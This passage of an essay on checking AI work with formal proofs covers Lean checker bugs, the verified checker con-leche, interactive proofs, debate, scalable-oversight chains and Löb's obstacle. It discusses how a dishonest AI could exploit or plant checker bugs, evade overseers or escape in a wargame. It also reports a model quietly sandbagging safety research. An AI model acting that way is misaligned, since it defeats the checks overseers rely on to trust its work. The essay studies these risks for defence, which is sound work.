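### Are stored proofs worth keeping?

Paulson thinks the Collatz affair counts against storing proofs. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and the independent checker nanoda had missed the error in this case too. Stored proofs also take up a lot of memory, and he compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere on a trailer but that won't start when you need it.

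Paulson also objects to how much Lean's kernel has to handle. Lean's logic has built-in rules for many kinds of data type, including the kind involved in the Collatz bug. HOL Light and HOL4 start from a few axioms and derive such types from them. Paulson says this derivation "really is like breaking rocks", but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake there can't create a contradiction. He recommends these two systems, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs as well.

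De Moura defended stored proofs in reply to a suggestion that Lean restrict metaprogramming. He said the restriction wouldn't help, because an attacker could also alter the computer's memory or write Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process. A stored proof makes this possible because the kernel can examine it without running any of the author's code.

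Paulson is right that complicated rules in the kernel create more places for bugs, but this is a criticism of Lean's logic, not of storing proofs. The proof assistant Metamath stores every proof, and people have written checkers for it in a few hundred lines of code. His point about independent checkers looked weaker within days, when one of them, nanoda, caught the mistakes that OpenAI's AI had found. This wasn't quite the case he had asked for, because nobody had used the mistakes to pass off a false theorem.

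Stored proofs also help against a dishonest AI because people can check them again later. An AI can build a false proof that exploits bugs in today's checkers, but it can't know which checkers people will write next year. Anyone who ran the latest nanoda on Kumar's file would have seen it fail.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 1% of false proofs. If their errors are independent, the proportion of false proofs that pass both is

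0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

The gain shrinks quickly if the same proofs tend to fool both checkers.

| Of the false proofs that fool one checker, the share that also fool the other | False proofs that pass both |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 500 |
| 100% (for example, because one checker copies the other's faulty code) | 1 in 100 |

In July, Mario Carneiro's checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because he had copied the kernel's code for handling data types, so running both checkers would not have protected against that bug.

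These figures also assume that false proofs turn up by chance. An AI that submitted false proofs at random would need about 100 attempts to fool one of the checkers and 10,000 to fool two independent ones. But an AI can download both programs and attack them separately. It then needs about 100 attempts to find a gap in each, or 200 in total, plus the work of exploiting both gaps in one proof. With five checkers, finding the gaps separately takes about 500 attempts, compared with 10 billion at random. Combining the gaps may be hard or impossible, since whatever fools one checker must also get past the others, but Kumar's file shows that it can be done with two checkers.

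Extra checkers are still worth having. According to a presentation by Lean, disagreements between independent kernels reveal bugs that neither would have caught alone. Developers can then fix those bugs before an attacker finds them. By December, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests and compares checkers, listed 36 of them, including programs in C++, Rust, Haskell and C#. But if an AI is deliberately looking for gaps, multiplying the checkers' error rates together does not give a reliable estimate of the chance that they all miss the same error.

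### A checker that Claude wrote

A better answer would be a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Carneiro had been working towards one for years. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative to Lean 4's official checker. Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that he could also use Lean to prove things about it. It could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official checker. In July 2026 his proof did not yet cover the data types where the bug was. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the bug when he tried to complete that part.

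Breitner didn't want to wait, so on 30 July he asked Claude to try something less ambitious, which was to modify nanoda so that it used set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, to justify every step it took. Whenever the checker decided that an expression had a certain type, it would also prove that the set representing the expression was a member of the set representing the type. This would have made individual results trustworthy without proving anything about the checker as a whole. The modified program could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it after a few weeks.

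The abandoned project produced one useful by-product, a tool that builds Lean's complicated data types out of a few basic ones and proves that they follow the right rules, much as Paulson would have wanted. Breitner calls the project a crucial step towards con-leche, the verified checker that followed.

In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) reports that Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof of its consistency, under Breitner's close supervision. The proof assigns a set to every statement and shows that whenever con-leche accepts a proof of a statement, that statement's set has a member. A contradiction is assigned the empty set, so con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction. Con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

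The proof depends on three assumptions, apart from working hardware:

- The set theory that supplies the sets contains no contradiction.
- The official kernel was right to accept the proof.
- The compiler and the runtime (the support code that every Lean program needs) turned con-leche's source code into a program that behaves as the code describes.

With con-leche, people have to trust the official kernel about only one theorem instead of every theorem. The kernel's bugs were the reason for writing con-leche, so relying on the kernel at all looks circular, but a bug would matter only if con-leche's own proof used it. That is unlikely to happen by accident, because the known bugs are so contrived. To do it deliberately, Claude would have had to know of an unfixed bug, plant a matching hole in con-leche, and hide both from Breitner. Because Lean stores the proof, sceptics can also run it through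 nanoda or any other checker that can read it. Running it through con-leche itself would provide much weaker evidence, because a checker with a planted hole could accept a false proof of its own soundness.

### Gödel's second theorem

Nobody can remove the assumption about set theory by proving within Lean that Lean is consistent, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no formal system meeting the conditions of the first theorem can prove its own consistency.

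Gödel's argument builds on his first incompleteness theorem. He constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G, and showed that if the system is consistent, it can't prove G. One can carry out that reasoning inside the system, so the system proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G and so be inconsistent.

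A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own consistency. The theorem doesn't rule out Claude's proof about con-leche, which shows only that con-leche is consistent if a particular set theory is.

This set theory has to be strong. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that showed how to translate ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, into a type theory like Lean's, and how to translate one such type theory back into ZFC with extra axioms saying that certain very large infinite sets exist. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, proves that Lean's type theory can establish the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. His proof uses none of Lean's optional axioms, only the rule that every statement is either true or false.

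It follows that ZF cannot prove Lean consistent. If ZF contained a contradiction, the derivation would be finite, so one could check it step by step in Lean and prove ZF inconsistent. By Carneiro's result, Lean also proves ZF consistent, so Lean would be inconsistent too. Therefore, if Lean is consistent, so is ZF. This argument works inside ZF, so if ZF could prove Lean consistent, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids.

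A hospital shouldn't need to worry much about the extra axioms. Mathematicians have studied them for decades without finding a contradiction, and a contradiction in ZFC itself would affect far more than the proof about the pump.

Consistency is not enough, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent when we add the axiom "ZFC contains a contradiction". But the extended system proves that a program which searches for a contradiction in ZFC will eventually stop, when in fact the program would run for ever.

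For rules like the pump's, consistency is enough to ensure that any rule the system proves is true. Suppose a consistent system proved "the gate never releases more than 10 units in an hour" about a gate program that can break this rule. The run that broke it would be finite, so one could trace that run inside the system and prove that the gate does exceed the limit, which would be a contradiction. The same reasoning applies to any rule whose violation shows up after finitely many steps.

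It doesn't apply to guarantees that something will eventually happen, but a newer result helps with those. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when ZFC with the extra axioms can. Such statements cover most of what people want to know about software, so anyone who trusts that set theory about a program can trust Lean's logic about it too.

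### From source code to running program

Con-leche's proof is about its source code, but the computer runs the machine instructions that a compiler makes from it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture why reading source code isn't enough. He described a compiler altered to do two things. When it compiles the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds both changes to the copy. An attacker can then delete the changes from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads that code will find nothing wrong, but if they compile it with the altered compiler, the new compiler will contain the changes too.

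A compiler corrupted like this could recognise con-leche's source code and produce a checker that accepts one extra theorem of the attacker's choice. The consistency proof would remain valid, because it doesn't cover the program the compiler produced.

Accidental faults are more likely, and AI has made them easier to find. In April 2026, kirancodes reported in *who watches the watchers* that a malformed 156-byte ZIP file could trigger a memory error in Lean's runtime. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another fault outside the kernel, in a low-level text-handling function, that made Lean mark a few nonsensical lines as a checked proof. The security company found this fault with help from GPT-5.6.

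Breitner's defence was to make a second version of con-leche, called con-ron, with different tools. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, the Rust-to-Lean translator, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Compiler or runtime faults could make both versions accept a false proof only if the tools for Lean and for Rust both went wrong. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that they share a bug.

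They aren't completely separate, since both languages normally use LLVM, a set of compiler components, to produce machine instructions. The Lean Kernel Arena also lists con-agua, a checker that needs no compiler because it is written directly in the instructions of one family of processors. Con-ron uses con-leche's algorithm and relies on its proof, so it offers no protection if the set theory turns out to be inconsistent.

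Lean 4.35, released in October, made this practical for ordinary users. A single command runs the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron on an exported copy of a proof. It also runs a version of the official kernel that is meant to stop rather than give a wrong answer when its memory becomes corrupted.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

These tools had their biggest test five weeks later, when Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities organised their joint statement around the four questions from Buzzard's post on Xena.

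1. *Is the formal statement right?* The proof used the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors, and all got the same exported file.
3. *Does it prove that statement?* Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and drew only on Mathlib. Comparator and a similar tool in con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same.
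4. *Is the proof valid?* Several checkers accepted the exported file.

The export was important because a proof in Lean's normal form can include programs that run while Lean processes it. Such a program might tamper with the kernel, as the bug of 22 July would have allowed. An exported file contains only definitions and proofs, so there is nothing to run. Sutherland found that this one took up 62 gigabytes and contained almost 1.5 million declarations. He confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. To check that nobody had altered the underlying library, he compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, and they matched byte for byte.

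| Checker | Language | Where it came from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Lean's developers | Accepted |
| nanoda | Rust | Chris Bailey | Accepted |
| lean4lean | Lean | Carneiro, who copied part of it from the official kernel | Accepted |
| con-leche | Lean | Claude, under Breitner's supervision | Accepted |
| con-ron | Rust | An AI translation of con-leche | Accepted |

Some runs failed at first, but these were failures of completeness (not accepting a valid proof) rather than soundness (accepting an invalid one). Lean4lean reached its step limit in five of the 175,187 files, and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one of its data types. A newer version of con-leche supported that type and accepted the proof.

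The five checkers are not fully independent, because lean4lean shares code with the official kernel and con-ron shares an algorithm with con-leche. Claude also helped write the proof, wrote con-leche, and ran Sutherland's checks for him through Claude Code. A suspicious reader could set aside con-leche, con-ron and Sutherland's log. That would leave nanoda and the official kernel, and many other people had the same exported file and could run both programs on it. The theorem could then be false only if the proof exploited an unknown bug in each of those two programs, and experts and AI had spent a summer searching hard for such bugs.

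Checking proofs this way will get harder as they grow. Sutherland needed about 50 gigabytes of memory to run con-leche on 17 million lines of Lean. De Moura mentions an existing project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries with over a billion. If the requirements grew in proportion, a billion lines would produce a 3.6-terabyte exported file and take about 3 terabytes of memory to check. De Moura says external checkers can't currently handle projects of this size, and that Lean's developers are working on more compact files and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

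## Does verifying a capable AI require another capable AI?

None of the five programs that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could have found it. They checked the work of a far more capable AI by applying fixed rules one step at a time. Their success is awkward for the bootstrapping argument, which runs like this:

1. People can't verify a highly capable AI unaided.
2. Whatever verifies it for them must be about as capable as it is.
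3. That verifier is then just as hard to trust, so it needs verifying too.
4. The same goes for the verifier's verifier, so the chain never ends.

People would probably need help to verify an AI that runs a whole hospital. The argument therefore depends on whether a verifier has to be as capable as the system it verifies.

### Who verifies the verifier?

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) proposed that mathematicians study verifiers themselves. His list includes single mathematicians, the mathematical community, proof-checking programs, and people working with such programs, as well as hypothetical verifiers such as a superintelligence. Real verifiers make mistakes, and he cites an estimate that at least a third of published mathematics papers contain errors. A second verifier can check the first, but then the second needs checking too. Having a verifier check itself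 doesn't end this chain, because a faulty verifier could wrongly report that it is correct. The chain usually ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody knows how to verify.

Yampolskiy concludes that more checking makes an error less likely but never rules it out. He argues that nobody can fully verify an AI, because an AI can act as a verifier and nobody can fully verify a verifier. He grants that people can have "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", and admits that his own argument is probably correct but not guaranteed to be.

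All this shows only that certainty is out of reach. By the same standard, nobody can verify the pump's gate or a pocket calculator, so the regress gives no reason to think a capable AI is harder to verify than a simple program. Yampolskiy separately argues that more capable systems are less predictable. He quotes Gerwin Klein, who led the verification of seL4, as saying that if a system can do something truly unexpected, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". But the pump's gate limits what the patient gets, however unpredictable the AI is.

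Gumbau Mezquita states the regress as a theorem about AI systems that rewrite themselves. Under certain conditions, one of which is that the rewriting procedure makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will change it from safe to unsafe or the reverse. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe (or staying unsafe) through a rewrite.

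He then considers a tower in which a second AI supervises the first, a third supervises the second, and so on. If every supervisor also rewrites itself, the theorem applies to each one. Adding a supervisor at the top only adds another uncertified system.

A weaker supervisor doesn't help either, he argues, because it sees only a limited number of cases. Suppose it tests the pump's AI on 1,000 patient charts. The AI could handle all of them correctly and fail on the next one. If the supervisor adds that chart to its tests, the next version could pass all 1,001 and still be unsafe because it fails on chart 1,002.

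### A checker does not have to be clever

That result about weak supervisors applies only to supervisors that judge a system by its behaviour in particular cases. A kernel instead checks a proof about the program's code. The proof about the gate covers dose sequences that nobody has tried, so an AI can't get around it by behaving well on a known list of test cases.

His case against strong supervisors also has a gap. He argues that a supervisor checking a fully general AI must be able to represent anything the AI might compute, and concludes that the supervisor must be a general AI itself. That doesn't follow, because any ordinary programming language can express every possible computation without being intelligent. The theorem about the tower also assumes that each supervisor rewrites itself, but developers don't have to let a proof checker do that.

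Gumbau Mezquita accepts much of this when he discusses practice. He agrees that a verifier can stay fast and simple if the AI has to attach a proof before it acts, though the AI then can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. He also allows for an AI that stops after each rewrite until the new version has passed verification. If it doesn't stop, it will act for a while as a version that nobody has approved. His theorems rule out a general method for certifying in advance that any such AI will stay safe through its later changes.

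The hospital doesn't need such a method for the pump. The AI could rewrite itself every night and the proof about the gate would still hold, because it never mentions how the AI works. If the hospital let the AI redesign the gate as well, it could keep the old gate in place until a kernel had accepted a proof about the new one. (An AI that tries to prove its successors' reasoning trustworthy runs into a separate problem in logic.)

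Ashby's law, the principle that a controller must be at least as complex as what it controls, is also less of an obstacle than it seemed. The gate has to handle every dose the AI might propose, but it doesn't have to account for the reasoning behind it.

### Questioning a prover nobody trusts

A verifier can check far more if it can question the prover as well as read a finished proof certificate. *State of the Art Report* (2023) defines an interactive proof as an exchange of messages between a verifier and a prover, after which the verifier accepts or rejects the claim based on those messages and its own random choices. The prover may be dishonest and have unlimited computing power.

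For example, take the formula f(x, y) = 2x + xy, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The four combinations of x and y give 0, 0, 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Suppose an AI claims that they add up to 6.

1. The verifier asks for a straight-line formula s(x) that equals f(x, 0) + f(x, 1) for every x. The honest answer is 5x. But s(0) + s(1) has to match the claimed total of 6, so the AI can't give that answer. It sends 4x + 1 instead, which gives 1 + 5 = 6.
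2. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and puts it into the AI's formula, which gives 41.
3. The AI is now committed to the claim that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 41. The verifier calculates 20 + 30 = 50 and rejects.

The lie would have gone undetected only if the random number had been 1, where 4x + 1 and 5x are equal. No other lie would have a better chance, because two different straight lines meet at most once. Computing power would not help the AI either, because it has to send its formula before it learns the number.

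Adding up four values directly would have been easier, but a formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ values. The verifier can repeat the first two steps 300 times, removing one variable each time, and finish with a single calculation. If the formula is linear in each variable and the verifier picks its numbers at random from a trillion possibilities, a false claim goes undetected with a probability of at most 300 in a trillion.

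In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a fast verifier asking random questions can check the answers to exactly those problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long the computer takes. The problems the verifier can check form the class IP, and those the computer can solve within that memory limit form the class PSPACE, so the result is written IP = PSPACE.

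The question of whether a machine with 300 bits of memory can ever reach an unsafe state belongs to this class. So there is an interactive proof even for a machine that scrambles its memory at every step, for which there may be no short ordinary proof. But the prover has to supply the answers, and the known general methods can require about as much work as following the machine through all its states, which no real AI could do for 2³⁰⁰ states. Shamir's theorem therefore shows that a verifier doesn't have to match the prover's abilities, but it doesn't make hard proofs easy to find.

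### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to act as the prover in an interactive proof. A person writes the verifier and proves that it will almost never accept a wrong answer, whatever the prover sends. The model then learns to produce answers that the verifier accepts.

Their test problem was to find the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. To prove it, the model supplies the multipliers −1 and 3, and the verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers and that

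84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. If the model answered 3 instead, no multipliers would work, because 84 and 30 are multiples of 6 and no combination of them can equal 3.

The models had 6.3 million parameters and worked with numbers up to 10,000.

| How the model was trained | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
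|---|---|---|
| On answers alone | 99.8% | – |
| On examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| On the same examples, then with a reward for each accepted proof | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| On examples that also showed steps of the working | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Someone who relied on the second model would have to reject about four in ten of its answers, nearly all of them correct. Requiring proofs usually has this drawback. But the user would never accept a wrong answer to this problem, even from a different model built to deceive them. A benchmark score of 99.8% doesn't provide that guarantee, because users can't tell from it whether a particular answer is wrong.

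Each model learned only one task, and a person had to write a verifier for that task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) trains the verifier as well. This may extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier by hand, but then somebody has to show that the trained verifier can't be fooled, which brings back part of the bootstrapping problem. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) doesn't change the model that solves the problem, but trains a second model to rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. The second model has to keep the first one's answer, so it can't switch to one that is easier to defend.

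### Five jobs

"Verifying an AI" covers several different jobs, which the bootstrapping argument treats as one. A job is safe to hand to an AI if the worst a careless or hostile AI could do is produce nothing acceptable, but not if it could lead people to approve a dangerous system.

| Job | For the pump | Can an untrusted AI do it safely? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the specification | Choosing the rule "at most 10 units in any 60 minutes" | No. If the rule leaves out a danger, the proof will still go through |
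| Modelling the world | Stating how much a worn motor can deliver | No. A false assumption can make a worthless guarantee provable |
| Finding the proof | Working out the induction about the gate | Yes. A sound checker rejects every false proof |
| Checking the proof | Running a kernel on the finished proof | Not by giving its opinion. It can write the checker if people have good evidence that the checker is sound, as with con-leche |
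| Judging whether the proof suffices | Deciding whether to connect the pump to a patient | No. There is no formal statement to check the verdict against |

So the circularity disappears for finding proofs, which used to be the most laborious of these jobs and is the one AI has transformed.

The circularity remains for writing the specification, modelling the world and judging the result. An AI can help with these too, but somebody has to decide whether its work is right. If the material is too long or too technical for people to judge, they need help, most obviously from another AI.

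An AI can't easily verify its own understanding of its instructions. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2026) considers an AI whose developers have told it to be helpful, be honest and protect privacy. Each term has two possible meanings. "Helpful" could mean giving users what they ask for or serving their best interests. "Honest" could mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting mistakes, and "privacy" could mean not sharing conversations or not recording them. Some of these meanings conflict. For instance, giving users what they ask for requires a record of the conversation, which rules out the stricter meaning of privacy, and actively correcting mistakes requires putting users' interests above their requests.

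Three terms have only eight combinations, but n terms have 2ⁿ. Young proves that finding a combination without clashes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But a simple program can quickly check a proposed combination against each constraint, and proofs are useful because they too are easier to check than to find.

However, the check establishes much less here. Five of the eight combinations in Young's example have no clashes, yet they describe quite different assistants. The program can confirm that a reading of the rules is consistent, but not that the developers intended it.

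### Splitting a judgement into small checks

It would help if people could question an AI about a specification the way the verifier questioned it about a sum. The verifier did this by putting 10 into a formula meant only for 0 and 1, but nobody has a formula for a doctor's judgement. A doctor can say whether a particular dose history is acceptable, but can't say what the answer would be if "yes" were 10 instead of 1.

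Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, design interactive proofs that work with human judgement anyway, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on any small group of answers. In one of their examples, an AI drafts a long legal contract, and a person would have to judge every passage to be sure it was right. Their method for such cases works roughly like this:

1. The AI predicts the human answer to every question, and sends a short fingerprint of the complete list so that it can't change any answer later.
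2. It proves that the overall verdict follows from the answers on the list.
3. The verifier picks some answers at random and asks a person whether they are right.

Suppose the verdict can be false only if more than 1% of the answers are wrong. If it is false, 200 random checks have at most about a 13% chance of missing every error, and 600 checks have at most about a 0.2% chance. These probabilities don't depend on the length of the contract.

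But safety often does depend on a single answer. One wrong judgement about a drug can kill a patient, however many others are right. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient method of this kind can work for every computation that relies on outside judgements, because the verifier may have to check every judgement. They suggest asking several people the same question, or rewording it, so that one mistake matters less. They haven't yet tested their methods in practice, and they leave open what to do when people can't describe the steps of the task, which may be normal with a very capable AI.

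People also make mistakes while checking. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include these mistakes in the theory. In their example, an organiser checks an AI's claim that a conference schedule has no clashes. If there is one clash among 100 requirements, checking one at random finds it 1% of the time. 300 random checks would still miss it about 5% of the time, so the organiser would do better to check all 100.

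Longer reviews are also more likely to reject sound claims, because in Zhang and colleagues' method a single failed check is enough to reject a claim. If a tired reviewer wrongly fails 2% of sound items, a sound claim has only a 36% chance of passing 50 checks. Zhang and colleagues show that many small checks can still beat one large one when each is easy enough to carry out reliably, but they assumed how difficult the checks were and didn't measure it in people. In their simulations, a second AI acted as the reviewer, and the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

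### Debate

A second AI could save the organiser most of this work by pointing to the two talks that clash. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person judges which is right. Each side has a reason to expose flaws in the other's answer, so the judge doesn't have to look everywhere for them.

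Debate suits some of the questions about the pump very well. If one AI defends the original clock-hour rule, the other can point to the doses at 9:55 and 10:05, and a doctor can decide which AI is right in a minute. In theory, debate can also settle any problem in PSPACE, and unlike Shamir's result, this still holds when the task depends on human judgement.

Chen and colleagues doubt the assumptions behind debate, which are that the two systems are equally able, that one of them has a reason to tell the truth, and that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The last assumption may be false. Researchers have found that a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a flaw that an honest opponent can't locate, even when it is clear that the conclusion is wrong. Two copies of the same model might also cooperate to deceive the judge.

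Experiments give debate some support. According to Zhang and colleagues, judges are more accurate when they hear a debate than when they question a single AI that argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also cite evidence that AI-written criticisms help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss. In a fact-checking study, however, AI explanations made people faster but also led them to accept answers that were convincingly wrong. This suggests that the main danger is hearing only one side, as a hospital would if it asked an AI to explain its own specification.

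### Chains of overseers

Another plan is to proceed in small steps. People check a fairly weak model and use it to check a slightly stronger one. Once they trust the stronger model, they use it to check the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to estimate how often this would work. Tegmark, who had earlier called proofs the only path to controllable AI, co-wrote the paper.

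Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. Their general ability was measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from people's votes between pairs of answers. A model 400 points ahead of another should win about ten votes out of eleven. The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the strongest opponent is 400 points ahead of the first overseer.

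| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out from conversation which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its ordinary tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company over five simulated months | 9.4% |

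The result for debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. All four rates fall further as the gap widens.

Nobody ran the chains themselves. Engels and colleagues measured single contests between many pairs of models, fitted a line to the results for each role, and calculated what the best chain would achieve. For an overseer with a rating of G in a particular game and an opponent with a rating of H, the chance that the overseer wins is

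p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A chain succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. To see when smaller steps help, suppose that skill in both roles rises by one point for each point of general ability, and that the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer.

| Overseer's lead over an equally able opponent | One step of 400 | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
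|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

When the game favours neither side, a chain makes things worse, because every extra step is another chance to fail. A chain helps only when the game favours the overseer, and even then not by much in these examples. So the design of the game matters far more than the number of steps. Proof checking favours the overseer about as much as a game can, because a stronger opponent gains nothing unless it finds a bug in the checker.

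In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more from general ability than the overseers did, mostly because more capable models more often wrote a hidden fault that worked, not because their faults were harder to spot. In the other three games, the overseers gained more, which is mildly encouraging. However, the models were only following instructions to deceive, and the games were much simpler than real oversight. The models also date from early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's systems would perform. Any chance of failure still compounds over generations. If each new generation of AI had a 10% chance of evading its overseer, the chance of getting through seven generations without a failure would be only 48%.

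### Reviewers with the same blind spots

That calculation assumes failures are independent. Real reviewers may fail together, especially if they are copies of one model or learned from the same data. As with proof checkers, a second reviewer adds little if it tends to miss the same faults as the first.

There is a little evidence about how well models judge their own work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models whether simple proofs were correct, and used the proof system Athena to determine the right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 91% of its own proofs and 89% of those by OpenAI's o3. o3 correctly judged 81% of its own proofs and 92% of Gemini's.

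So o3 did 11 points worse on its own work. Its proofs may be harder to judge, since Gemini also found them slightly harder, but that would explain only about two points of the difference. The rest may well be a blind spot, though two models are too few to show how common such blind spots are. For safety, overall accuracy matters less than how often a model accepts a faulty proof of its own compared with a faulty proof by another model, which the researchers also calculated.

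A reviewer may also find a flaw and not report it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. If the same thing happened in a review of the pump's specification, the hospital would see only a report that listed no problems.

Using models from different developers should make shared blind spots less likely, and reviewers can be asked for evidence that people can check themselves. A reviewer that claims a rule is too weak can supply a dose history that obeys the rule and harms the patient. Anyone can check that history without trusting the reviewer. But a reviewer that claims a rule is good enough can't supply similar evidence, because no single example can show that the rule covers every case.

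People will also have to choose what to check. In a 2026 thesis for ARIA, Ammann hopes that a small human team can oversee a much larger group of AI agents if its tools direct people's attention to the decisions that most need it. If an untrusted AI selects those decisions, it can leave out the one that matters. The team can guard against this by also choosing some decisions at random, which the AI can't predict. Random checks will probably reveal an AI that often cuts corners, but they are a poor way to find a single serious flaw, as the conference organiser's 300 checks showed.

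## Can an AI prove that its successor is safe?

An AI that designs its own successor faces the same difficulty as its human overseers, because it has to judge a system more capable than itself. The hospital could let the pump's AI redesign the gate, as long as the old gate stayed in place until a kernel accepted a proof about the new one. But the kernel never changes under that plan. Suppose instead that the AI may replace everything, including the part that decides which proofs to accept.

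Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove in some formal system T that the action is safe. It has designed a more capable successor that will follow the same rule with the same T. Switching the successor on is also an action, so the AI must first prove that doing so is safe.

It can't go through the successor's future actions one by one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, spent years on this problem, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives the reason. An AI that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle. The AI therefore needs a general argument:

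1. The successor will act only when it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves safe is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The AI can establish the first claim by studying the successor's program. It can't prove the second in T if T is consistent, even though it already relies on T for its own actions.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to the same kind of formal system as Gödel's theorems:

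if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S.

Löb's theorem says that if a formal system T, with computably listable axioms and enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs, proves "if T proves S, then S", then T proves S. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S". Adding "not S" to T as an axiom gives a system that proves T does not prove S, and therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem this extended system is inconsistent, so T proves S.

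1. Add the axiom "S is false" to T, and call the new system T*.
2. T* proves "T does not prove S", because if T did prove S, S would be true.
3. T* contains a contradiction exactly when T proves S, since deriving a contradiction from "S is false" is a way of proving S. So by proving "T does not prove S", T* has proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T* must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

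Now let S be "releasing 500 units at once is safe". If T proved that every action it proves safe is safe, it would also prove that if T proves S, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove S. The same argument applies to every other action, so an AI that could endorse all of T's proofs in advance would approve every action. An AI with a reliable T can't endorse all of those proofs, so its own rule stops it from building a successor that follows exactly the same rule.

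T can prove "if T proves that a dose of 2 units is safe, then it is safe" only if T can also prove directly that the dose is safe. The AI would therefore have to examine individual actions again. The obstacle remains when computing power is limited, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for agents that can search only proofs of limited length.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 draft *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. An agent "tiles" if it approves of successors with the same essential design, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Because of the obstacle, an AI that requires proof that its successor is safe can't get one in the obvious way, so its designers have to give it a different argument or a less strict rule. The obstacle doesn't show that the successor would be dangerous.

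### Running out of theories

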